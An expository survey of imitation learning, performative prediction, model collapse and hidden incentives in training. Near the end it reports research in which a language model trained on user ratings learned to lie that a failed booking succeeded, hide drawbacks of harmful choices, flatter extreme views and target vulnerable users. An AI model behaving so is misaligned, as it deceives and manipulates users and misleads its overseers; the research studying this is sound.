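Ye and colleagues first trained a learner on full expert sessions. They then compared recording more full sessions with having the expert continue the learner's unfinished sessions for a few turns. On command-line tasks, a learner trained with three-turn continuations scored 5.4 percentage points higher than the best result from full sessions (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.4), and the total expert cost was 83% lower. On questions that require several Wikipedia searches, two-turn continuations raised the score by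 0.5 points and cut the cost by 20%.

Having the expert label a single action, as in the original DAgger, worked less well. On the command-line tasks, training on three expert turns instead of one raised the score by 7.8 points and cost 11% more. One action may not be enough to show the learner how to recover from a mistake. In a text game about household chores, even letting the expert finish each session gave no clear gain over the best result from full sessions.

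Discarding the continuations in which the expert failed reduces the amount of training but not the cost of the expert, which has already done the work. Asking the expert for help only with sessions the learner had failed cut that cost by 30% on the Wikipedia questions and 42% in the household game. It also lowered accuracy on the questions by about half a point, but training only on the first three turns of each continuation nearly removed that loss.

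On-policy distillation took longer to reach a lower success rate. In a separate test on the household game, three-turn continuations produced a learner that succeeded in 77.2% of tasks in unfamiliar homes after 0.67 hours on one H100 chip. Distillation reached 72.9% at best in a 9.9-hour run.

The study collected continuations only once, from one fixed learner. Retraining changes how the learner acts, which can lead it into situations that the first collection missed. The study does not measure how much a second round of collection would add.

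### When plain copying is enough

The quadratic bound assumes that we know only a policy's average error rate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) derives a better bound for policies trained with log loss, the usual loss for language models. Log loss penalises a policy more when it gives the expert's action less probability.

Instead of adding up errors step by step, they considered the chance that a policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. This chance is the same whether the policy or the expert is acting, since both meet the same situations until they first disagree. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, the range of the total reward. Let n be the number of recorded runs and M the number of candidate policies. With probability 1 − δ, the average reward lost is at most

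8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

The bound does not depend explicitly on the length of the task. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and 95% confidence, the policy loses at most 8.5% of the maximum total reward, R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps, T, and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation and that the candidate policies include the expert's own. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If it has separate parameters for each step, ln(M) grows with T and the penalty for long tasks returns. The kart policy calculated its steering as a weighted sum of pixel values from a small image. It probably could not have matched a human driver however much data it had, so its failure is consistent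 with the new bound.

Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert brings no improvement in general. They constructed tasks with only two situations and two actions in which every method has a loss at least proportional to T/n, even when mistakes can be corrected with little loss and the learner can ask for labels as DAgger does. DAgger can still do better in particular cases, such as when the policy has separate parameters for each step. It may also help in practice when the policy cannot fully represent the expert, a case the main theory does not cover.

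In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the loss once the rewards were scaled to the same range. Copying is harder when the expert acts partly at random. The loss then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and again no amount of querying improves this rate in general.

The length of a task is therefore a weak reason to collect an expert's labels. A better reason is a measured gap between the policy's error in situations the expert brings about and its error in situations it brings about itself.

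### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument depends on the policy matching the expert exactly for whole runs. A policy that chooses a steering angle almost never matches the expert exactly, even if its average error is small. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that errors can grow exponentially in this setting, even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself.

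They proved that for some stable systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from recordings can have an error that grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, up to a ceiling. At that rate, the initial error grows about 130-fold over 100 steps. The result holds for every training method that doesn't interact further with the system or the expert, and adding the same random noise to every action does not prevent this growth.

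The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. Each system has an expert that keeps it steady but would make the other system unstable. A policy could be safe in both systems by doing nothing, but it would then be a poor copy of either expert. A policy that copies well will destabilise one of the systems, because its reactions to its own small errors make those errors larger.

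In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning built up large errors. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, did better. It improved further when it carried out four or eight actions at a time without checking their results, a practice called action chunking. A policy cannot react to its own errors during a chunk, and in a stable system those errors have time to fade. But over the whole run, sending no commands did better than any of the learned policies.

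These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but its loss did not grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues proved, however, that if the system itself may be unstable, no method can rule out exponential growth using recordings alone. They also found that ordinary copying works well if the expert's recordings are spread out enough to cover the area around its usual path.

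### Adding noise to the expert's demonstrations

Disturbing the expert can make the recordings cover a wider range of situations. DART, a method developed by Laskey and colleagues, adds random noise to the expert's commands during a demonstration. The expert has to correct the resulting errors, so the recordings include recoveries. The policy trains on the commands the expert intended, without the noise. This avoids running a half-trained policy on a physical robot, which can be dangerous, and spares people the tedious work of labelling its mistakes.

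The noise should resemble the errors the policy will make. DART trains a policy on some initial demonstrations, measures how its commands differ from the expert's on demonstrations kept out of training, and sets the noise to match. If the actions come from a fixed list and the policy disagrees with the expert 5% of the time, for example, DART replaces 5% of the expert's actions with others chosen at random. The engineers can also scale the noise up, since the policy will probably make larger errors when it runs by itself.

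Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking and running robots, with a trained program as the expert. Its policies did as well as DAgger's on all four. For the most complex robot, a humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran to collect its data received over 80% less reward than the expert. Noise not matched to the policy's errors worked badly.

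In a physical test, four people taught a robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave 40 demonstrations per method. The robot succeeded 79% of the time with DART and 49% with plain copying. Raising DART's noise level lowered the success rate to 72%, perhaps because the noise made the task harder to demonstrate well.

DART covers only the area around the expert's path. A policy that makes one large mistake may still end up in a situation the recordings do not cover, and DAgger would be more likely to collect examples there. Adding noise also has no benefit if the policy can match the expert perfectly and there is plenty of data.

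### When DAgger ends with a poor policy

DAgger can satisfy its guarantee and still perform badly. The guarantee compares DAgger's policies with the best single policy for all the situations collected, and that policy may be poor. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, explain that early policies can add data from situations a competent policy would never meet, and later policies have to fit this data too. Lee and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Cheng and Boots that DAgger may never reach a policy with low loss.

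A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a controller has one setting, between −10 and 10. Setting x leads to situations where 2x would copy the expert best, and the loss is the squared distance from 2x. A setting of 0 would copy the expert perfectly. If DAgger starts at 1, each new setting is twice the average of the earlier ones, so the settings go 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the limit of 10. The loss there is 100, but the average regret still shrinks to zero because no other permitted setting fits the collected data better.

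If the best setting were half of x instead of twice x, the sequence would be 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on towards 0. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to a ratio. Its numerator measures how strongly a change in the policy alters the loss through the situations it brings about, and its denominator measures how sharply the loss curves. When the ratio is below 1, the best policy for the current situations moves less than the policy itself does, so DAgger has a chance of catching up. The ratio is 2 when the best setting is twice x and 0.5 when it is half of x. A similar ratio matters when a company repeatedly retrains a deployed predictor.

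Lee and colleagues propose judging each policy by its dynamic regret, the gap between its loss in the situations it has just brought about and the lowest loss any policy could achieve in them. They also propose adjusting regularisation, a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss and so lowers the ratio. In simulations of pole balancing and walking, this adjustment reduced the swings from one policy to the next. However, a heavy penalty can also make the policy imitate the expert less closely.

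An engineer can estimate the same gap by training a second policy on only the latest round of data and testing both policies on held-out situations from that round. If the second policy does much better, the older data may be making the first one worse. The second policy needs to be run before anyone adopts it, since its actions will bring about different situations.

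## Retraining a predictor whose predictions change the outcome

When a predictor becomes less accurate, companies usually retrain it on recent data. If its predictions change the outcome, those data reflect the old version's effect, and the new version will have a different one. For example, a bank that bases interest rates on predicted risk might retrain its model every year on borrowers whose rates depended on the previous year's version. DAgger also collects new data from each new policy, but it keeps all the earlier data, whereas this bank uses only the latest year's.

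Repeated retraining may settle on one model or keep swinging between several. Even if it settles, a different model might have done better.

### Performative risk, stability and optimality

Perdomo and colleagues defined these possibilities exactly. Let L(θ, φ) be the average loss of model φ on the data that arise when model θ is in use. The performative risk of θ is L(θ, θ), its average loss on the data that arise when θ itself is in use.

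A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on θ's data:

L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, φ) for every model φ

Retraining would leave such a model unchanged. A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

L(θ, θ) ≤ L(φ, φ) for every model φ

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a company can check whether a predictor is stable with data from a single deployment. To check whether it is optimal, the company would need to know how every alternative predictor would perform on the data that deploying it would produce.

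### A coin that responds to its forecast

An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the two can differ. Each coin has a visible mark X, which is 1 or −1. The forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θX, and the real chance is 0.5 + μX + bθX, where μ is the effect of the mark and b is the feedback strength. Suppose μ and b are both 0.2.

Ordinary learning from flips made before any forecast gives θ = 0.2. The forecast for a coin marked 1 is then 70%, but publishing it raises the real chance to 74%. Each retraining corrects the forecast to match the latest flips:

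new θ = 0.2 + 0.2 × old θ

The sequence 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, ... approaches 0.25, where the forecast equals the coin's probability. With squared loss, the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.333.

| Model | θ | Forecast for a coin marked 1 | Real chance of heads | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
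| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast describes the coin's chances less accurately, but it pushes the coin further from 50–50. This makes the coin easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the exaggeration raises it. If the forecaster retrained the optimal model, θ would fall to 0.267 and then drift back to 0.25.

The gap can be much larger when feedback is strong. Suppose μ is 0.1 and b is 0.6. Retraining still converges to θ = 0.25, with a loss of 0.1875. But the loss keeps falling as θ rises to 0.5, the highest value that gives a valid probability. At θ = 0.5, the forecaster predicts heads with certainty for every coin marked 1, those coins land heads 90% of the time, and the loss is 0.1.

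### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness

Sensitivity is the most that the induced distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Strong convexity is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. Smoothness is the most that the slope of the loss can change when either the parameters or a data point moves by one unit.

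Moving the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most the sensitivity, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most sensitivity × smoothness. As with DAgger, a sharply curved loss limits how far the best model then moves, so the next model moves by at most

sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity

If this ratio is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model, and ten retrainings cut it about a thousandfold. In the first coin example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

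Retraining can fail if the outcome changes abruptly at some forecast value. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, as if drivers avoided a road whenever its congestion forecast reached 0.5. A model trained on the empty road forecasts 0, so drivers fill the road. The next model forecasts 1, so they avoid it again. Retraining alternates between these two forecasts forever because no stable forecast exists.

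Retraining can also fail when the loss has no curvature, even if the feedback is very weak. Suppose the loss is the outcome multiplied by a setting between −1 and 1, and the outcome has the same sign as the previous setting. The loss is then a straight line in the current setting, so its lowest point is always at one end. A positive outcome, however small, moves the setting to −1, and the negative outcome that follows moves it back to 1.

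Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with the records of 18,357 borrowers, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The simulated applicants tried to lower their predicted risk by adjusting three of ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. These adjustments did not change their real chance of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants' features had low sensitivity to changes in the model, and diverged when the sensitivity was high.

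In this simulation the strong convexity was about 0.054 and the smoothness at least 2, so the theorem could guarantee convergence only for sensitivities below about 0.027. Only one setting, 0.01, met that condition. Taking a single small training step per round also converged at low sensitivities, even though no setting met the stricter condition for that method. A company whose predictor fails the condition should watch whether successive versions are getting closer together, since they may still converge.

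Most neural networks do not meet the condition, again because their losses are not convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming that the data respond to a model's predictions and not directly to its parameters. The loss then only has to curve upwards as the prediction changes, which squared loss does. But the result requires a stricter measure of how far the data move, which rules out cases where one model leads to kinds of data that never occur under another. If averaging two available models can give a model outside the available set, as is usual for networks of a fixed size, the paper guarantees only that retraining comes close to a stable model.

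These results assume that people have finished responding before each retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a new recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to learn what a model rewards. A bank that retrains every month would be training on data from people still adjusting to earlier versions.

### Strong feedback and stable signals

A model that decides what millions of people see may have more influence on the outcome than anything else does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that retraining can still be useful there if some part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. For a video site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video, the stable signal might be the video's quality. The site gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place, which makes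 people watch them for longer:

average watch time = a × quality + b × prediction

Ordinary retraining with squared loss would set each new prediction equal to this average. Hardt adds a penalty to the loss, c times the squared prediction, which pulls every prediction towards zero:

new prediction = (a × quality + b × old prediction) / (1 + c)

Each retraining multiplies an error in the old prediction by b / (1 + c). The predictions converge to a / (1 + c − b) times quality from any starting point if b lies between −(1 + c) and 1 + c. The penalty weakens the feedback here, whereas such penalties are usually used to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data.

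Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 1.5, and all predictions start at zero. With no penalty, they rise to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.475 times quality in the first three rounds and exceed 11 times quality after ten. Any error in the starting predictions grows by half each round, so a video that the first model overrated stays overrated. With a penalty of 1, the predictions rise to 0.05, 0.0875 and 0.116 times quality in the first three rounds and approach 0.2 times quality. Any starting error shrinks by a quarter each round, and about 6% of it remains after ten.

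The penalised predictions rank the videos correctly but give the wrong watch times. When the predicted watch time is 0.2 times a video's quality, people watch for 0.4 times its quality, twice as long as predicted. This may not matter to a site that only needs a ranking. A bank that needs the real probability of default cannot double its predictions before using them, because that would also double their effect on borrowers and bring back the strong feedback.

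A stable model also exists without the penalty. It predicts watch time as a / (1 − b), or −0.2, times quality. (The figures can be negative if we measure watch time relative to the average.) If the site used this model, people would watch each video for 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 times quality, as predicted, so retraining would not change the model even though it ranks the best video last. In practice the site would be unlikely to keep this model, because any small error would grow by half at each retraining.

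For rankings, Hardt's alternative to the penalty is to rescale all the predictions to the same overall size after each retraining. This works for positive feedback of any strength, but it is slow when the feedback is strong. In the example, the error is guaranteed to fall by only about 6% per round, so a tenfold reduction could take 36 rounds, compared with about eight using the penalty of 1.

Hardt's paper suggests that if clicks depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on quality, repeated retraining will settle on quality. That holds if prominence helps every item equally. If the feedback strength, b, differs between items, each one settles at a different multiple of its signal. Suppose one video has a signal of 0.1 and a feedback strength of 0.5, and a slightly worse one has a signal of 0.09 and a feedback strength of 0.8. Without a penalty, the better video settles at 0.2 and the worse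 one at 0.45. A penalty of 1 does not correct the order; it would have to be above 2.5.

The basic result also assumes that the average outcome is a straight-line function of the prediction, that a and b stay constant, and that the model can represent the average outcome exactly. Every kind of case must keep appearing in the data, so the result does not cover a bank that stops lending to some applicants. Hardt extends the mathematics to some curved responses and to feedback that changes over time, but the paper has no experiments with real platforms.

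### Measuring the feedback from two retrainings

Noise added to predictions can reveal the feedback strength, as Wager and colleagues showed. Hardt gets the same quantity from three successive versions of a model, with no noise added:

b = (1 + c) × (third version − second version) / (second version − first version)

In the coin example, c is 0 and the versions are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248. The two changes are 0.04 and 0.008, so b = 0.008 / 0.04 = 0.2. The forecaster can then calculate the mark's effect as 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the stable point as 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25, without retraining again. For a model that makes many predictions, b is the average product of the two changes divided by the average square of the earlier change.

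The formula gives the stable point even if retraining diverges. But if b is above 1, jumping to that point would give the video site the model that ranks the best video last, so an engineer should check b first.

Small changes between versions also make the estimate of b unreliable. With fresh flips in every round, the forecaster would need about 95,000 flips per round to estimate b from these three versions with a standard error of 0.05. If the forecaster instead started by forecasting 50% for every coin, the earlier change would be 0.2 instead of 0.04, and about 4,000 flips per round would be enough. The best time to measure feedback may therefore be just after a large change to the model.

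Drift can distort the estimate even more. Suppose the mark's effect rises, for reasons unrelated to the forecasts, from 0.2 to 0.22 before the last retraining. The third version is then 0.268, and the formula gives b = 0.028 / 0.04 = 0.7. A randomly chosen group whose predictions stay fixed would help separate drift from feedback.

### Confidence intervals for a moving model

A retrained model inherits part of its predecessor's sampling error, because the predecessor influenced the data. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a confidence interval allows for this inherited error. For a model with one parameter, let g be how far the next version moves when the current one moves by one unit. Then

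variance of next version = g² × variance of current version + variance from new sample

If g is 0.57, the variance levels off at about 1.5 times that of a single round. A 95% interval that ignored the inherited part would be too narrow, containing the true value about 89% of the time.

Gao and colleagues found almost exactly this in a simulated lending market. Higher interest rates drove away low-risk borrowers, leaving a riskier population for the next round of training. They ran the simulation 10,000 times with strong feedback (g of about 0.57). After 20 rounds, in 88.8% of runs, intervals that ignored inherited error contained the value that unlimited data would have given, compared with 94.7% for intervals that included that error.

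Inherited error made little difference in three settings with weaker feedback. But in all three, an interval calculated after the first retraining contained the stable point only 80% to 85% of the time. Under strong feedback, the interval contained it just 4.4% of the time. The narrow interval correctly described the first retrained model, but further retraining would end at a different model.

One of the weaker settings was a program that sends questions to a fast or a slow mode of a small language model. It collects five answers to each question, and the mode that produced the best answer becomes the training example. The more often the program tries the slow mode, the more chances that mode has to produce the best answer. The program's use of the slow mode rose from 50% of questions at the start to 53% at the stable point.

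When nobody knows how the data respond to the deployed model, the method requires deploying a slightly altered model for each parameter and fitting a model of the response. To cover the stable point, it also needs an upper bound on how far retraining still has to move the model. Both requirements are easier to meet with five parameters than with billions.

### Calibrated forecasts that tell people nothing

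A forecaster can reach stable predictions even when repeated retraining would make them swing back and forth. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that calibrated forecasts are always possible if predictions affect only the outcome, not the inputs, and outcomes stay within a fixed range. This holds even when a small change in the prediction causes a jump in the outcome, as can happen when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted score falls below a cut-off.

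The method makes forecasts one case at a time, choosing each forecast to offset past errors. It then handles every new case with a version of the predictor picked at random from its history. On the road that empties when the forecast reaches 0.5, for example, forecasting 0.5 half the time and slightly less the rest of the time would make the average congestion 0.5. The forecasts would be right on average, but a driver could not use them to know whether the road was clear.

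In a more extreme example from the paper, an event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Choosing at random between 50% and a slightly higher number gives almost perfectly calibrated forecasts with a squared loss of about 0.25, the highest possible performative risk in this example. Always forecasting 0%, or always forecasting 100%, gives a loss of about 0.01.

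Suppose 1% of students graduate when the forecast chance of graduating is 0%, and 99% graduate when it is 100%. Both forecasts are optimal under squared loss, so a school that cares which outcome occurs has to use a loss that also counts graduations. The performative prediction framework allows this. Whether training would give a predictor an incentive to steer outcomes this way is a separate question.

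A stable model can also be harmful, because stability means only that the data collected while the model is in use provide no reason to replace it. The hospital model, for example, caused flagged patients to lose their treatment and then, after retraining, accurately predicted their deaths.

### Looking for the optimum

Retraining leaves out part of the effect of changing a model. At the coin's stable point, a small increase in θ leaves the loss on the existing flips unchanged, because θ = 0.25 already fits them best. But the increase also changes the coin, which lowers the loss by about 0.1 for each unit of θ. A forecaster looking for the optimum has to estimate this effect of the coin's change on the loss.

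| Approach | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | Fresh outcomes after each deployment | It may diverge or settle on a poor model |
| Modelling the response | Outcomes under varied models or predictions | The assumed form of the response may be wrong |
| Following the slope of the performative risk | A response model, or data from slightly altered versions | It may stop at a local low point |
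| Bandit search | Results from many different deployments | Users bear the cost of the poor models it tries |

Modelling the response has three steps, which Kehrenberg and colleagues take from Lin and Zrnic. The company deploys a range of models, fits a mathematical description of how the data changed, and uses it to calculate the best model. More data reduce the error from fitting the description but not the error from choosing the wrong kind of description. As a safeguard, the company can consider a range of responses similar to the estimated one and choose the model with the best worst-case performance across them.

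Data from a single fixed model are usually not enough to show how its predictions affect outcomes. If a school's model always gives students with low marks a poor forecast, the school cannot use its records to separate the effect of low marks from the effect of the forecast. Randomly varying the forecasts would let the school compare students who had the same marks but received different forecasts.

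A bandit method treats each possible model as an option whose performance it can learn only by trying it. It needs few assumptions about the response but many trials. Mofakhami and colleagues compare how many retrainings it takes to come within a distance δ of a stable model and of the optimum. The number grows with ln(1/δ) for a stable model, but with (1/δ)^d for the optimum using one bandit method, where d measures how many dimensions the models vary in. If δ is 0.1 and d is 5, the bandit method needs about 100,000 retrainings, ignoring constant factors.

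Finding the optimum often brings little benefit when feedback is weak. With a feedback strength of 0.08, the figure calculated for the bank from the Mexican experiment, the optimal coin forecast would have a loss only 0.2% lower than the stable one. With μ at 0.1 and b at 0.6, the reduction was 47%. It makes sense to estimate b before searching for the optimum, and to search only if the loss measures what the organisation wants.

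There is little real-world evidence for choosing between these methods. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real data set that records how a population responded to a range of deployed models. Most experiments add an invented response to an ordinary data set, so they show how well a method handles that response but not how common such a response is.

### Retraining on model-generated text

Language models change their own future training data when the text they produce goes online and into later training sets. Models that train repeatedly on their own output gradually get worse, a problem called model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

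Rare material is especially easy to lose. If a phrase appears in one of every thousand samples on average, a set of 1,000 generated samples has a 37% chance of omitting it. If a model is trained only on a set that omits the phrase, its training data contains no evidence that the phrase exists, and the same is true of any later model trained only on its output.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) argued that this decline depends on replacing the real data with generated data. When each generation's output was added to the original data instead, the collapse did not occur.

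A simple calculation shows why the two results are compatible. Suppose each model learns only the average of a set of numbers, then generates a new set of the same size around that average. If each set replaces the last, every generation adds a fresh sampling error of full size, so after 100 generations the expected squared error is 100 times that of the first model. If the sets accumulate, the second generation's new error counts for only half as much, the third's for a third, and so on. The expected squared error is then

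1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times that of the first model, and it never exceeds 1.65 times.

Accumulating data therefore limits the damage but does not remove it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that the growing share of generated data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. Researchers use "collapse" for several different problems. Gerstgrasser and colleagues were concerned with error that grows without limit, but they list others, such as output that narrows to a few types or exaggerates earlier models' quirks. A limit on average error would not necessarily prevent these other problems.

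Hardt treats fresh human text as the stable signal and generated text as the model's own influence. If a fixed share of each training set is fresh and the latest model wrote the rest, each retraining multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by the share that was generated. With 10% fresh text, the distance falls to a tenth of its starting value in 22 rounds.

The fresh share can shrink over time, provided it shrinks slowly enough. The starting error eventually disappears if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains permanently if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

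Keeping all the old generated text makes correction much slower, because each round's new human text is a smaller share of the total. If half of each addition is new human text, cutting the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds, and if only a tenth is, it takes about ten billion times as many.

This is compatible with the advice to accumulate data, because the two analyses deal with different errors. Hardt assumes unlimited data in each round, so there is no sampling error, and a model trained only on its own output would stay the same. Hardt's result describes how quickly fresh text corrects a model that started wrong. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with real data and ask whether new errors build up. An organisation can address both by keeping all its real text but only the latest generated text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* reports that a similar arrangement avoids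 collapse if the generated share is small.

All of these remedies require some text that the model did not influence. Human writing may not fully meet this requirement if the writers have picked up phrases or mistakes from a model. Their writing would count as fresh in Hardt's formula, although part of it is feedback.

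## Checking whether training rewards a system for changing its evidence

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks gets a higher score when hard-to-predict visitors leave the site. It may lose them by accident, because it served them badly. Its training may also reward it for losing them, whether or not it ever learns to act on that reward. Or it may already have learned to choose articles that drive them away.

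These cases can look the same in the click records, but they need different fixes. A more capable recommender may end the departures if they are accidental, but may cause more of them if training rewards them.

Krueger and colleagues define terms for these differences. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

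Designers often want an incentive to stay hidden, but they may not know that it exists or what is hiding it, and may then reveal it with a harmless-looking change to the training. Hiding an incentive also differs from forbidding the behaviour. A recommender with no incentive to change its readers' interests may still change them by accident, whereas one rewarded for keeping those interests fixed would have a reason to stop readers from changing their minds, even in response to a good argument.

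### Tests that reward a small sacrifice

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because the task is too hard. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" easy enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the prediction test, the learner forecasts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner's forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number in the next round will be exactly zero. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, forecasting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Forecasting just over 0.5 for the second number every time lowers this to about 1.25. The learner passes if it keeps forecasting zero for both.

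The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent's discount factor, the weight it gives to future rewards, to zero. An agent that cares only about the current round should defect, so it passes the test if it defects.

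Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop of meta-learning, a second learning process that adjusts the first. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The losses and rewards stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed.

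An outer loop that evaluates learners over several rounds can favour those that sacrifice reward now for more later. But learners failed even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop favoured cooperation because of a correlation between rounds, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, which makes its current reward higher.

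Suppose five learners always cooperate, and then one of them switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 in that round while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it over one of them. In the next round it earns −0.5, because it is playing against its own earlier defection. If the outer loop replaces the lowest scorer with the highest after every round, all five learners are cooperating again after five rounds.

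Two further experiments distinguished between the explanations. In the first, a different outer loop added up the rewards over each interval, and agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round. The second had no outer loop, but an agent trained by Q-learning, which here estimates the average reward of each action, still learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. When such an agent mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 0.5 and makes defecting look better. If the agent then switches to defecting, it earns −0.5 in each later round until cooperating looks better again.

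The Q-learning result depended on a contrived start. The researchers gave the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without these steps, the agent always learned to defect.

### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to a different copy after each step. The effects of its cooperation or defection then fall on the next learner to arrive in that copy, not on the learner itself. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop makes its selection.

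Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time. It worked less well when there were ten learners and selection happened after every round. Agents in that setup still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### The recommender experiment

The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of visitor and ten types of article. In each round a visitor arrives, and more loyal types are more likely to appear. A small neural network trained to predict clicks chooses the top article, and the visitor clicks on something based on their interests. That type of visitor then becomes more or less loyal, depending on how much the top article interested them. Their interest in that kind of article also grows slightly, whether or not they clicked on it.

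Any recommender on this site causes a self-induced observation shift, because the researchers built the shift into the simulation. They tested whether an outer loop of population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten rounds, would increase the shift. They ran 20 matched pairs of trials, training 20 recommenders with the outer loop in one trial of each pair and 20 without it in the other.

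With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of visitors changed faster, and visitors' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred rounds, the site usually had only one type of visitor left. A more accurate recommender might change its visitors more for other reasons, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop changed their visitors more than those trained without it, and at low accuracy they changed them less. Only fairly good recommenders seem to have benefited from changing their visitors.

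This pattern held only if visitor types were about equally common at the start and the mix of visitors changed faster than their interests. The simulation shows that an outer loop can reveal such an incentive, but not how often this happens on real sites.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the site become increasingly different. If one copy has mostly sports fans and another mostly readers of political news, a recommender that moves between them needs to behave differently in each. A company that rotated its models among separate groups of users could have the same problem.

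### A later test with language models

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. They did this in repeated rounds, each time collecting conversations with the latest version of the model.

In two of their four settings, the conversation continued after the model's first reply, so that reply could affect later ratings. In one, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the other, a user wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more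 highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

In the other two settings, the conversation ended after one reply. The model learned to encourage users' harmful wishes and to agree with extreme political opinions. This still gamed the ratings, but the model was telling users what they already wanted to hear, and it could not change what they would say next.

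When only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and treated most others properly. An average over all users would therefore hide most of the problem. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

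### Forecasts that make themselves accurate

A system that only makes forecasts can also gain by influencing the outcomes it forecasts. People who pay for forecasts often use a strictly proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected score only to a forecaster who reports its real beliefs. This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

One such rule is the quadratic score. If p is the forecast chance of an event, then

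score = 2 × probability given to what happened − p² − (1 − p)²

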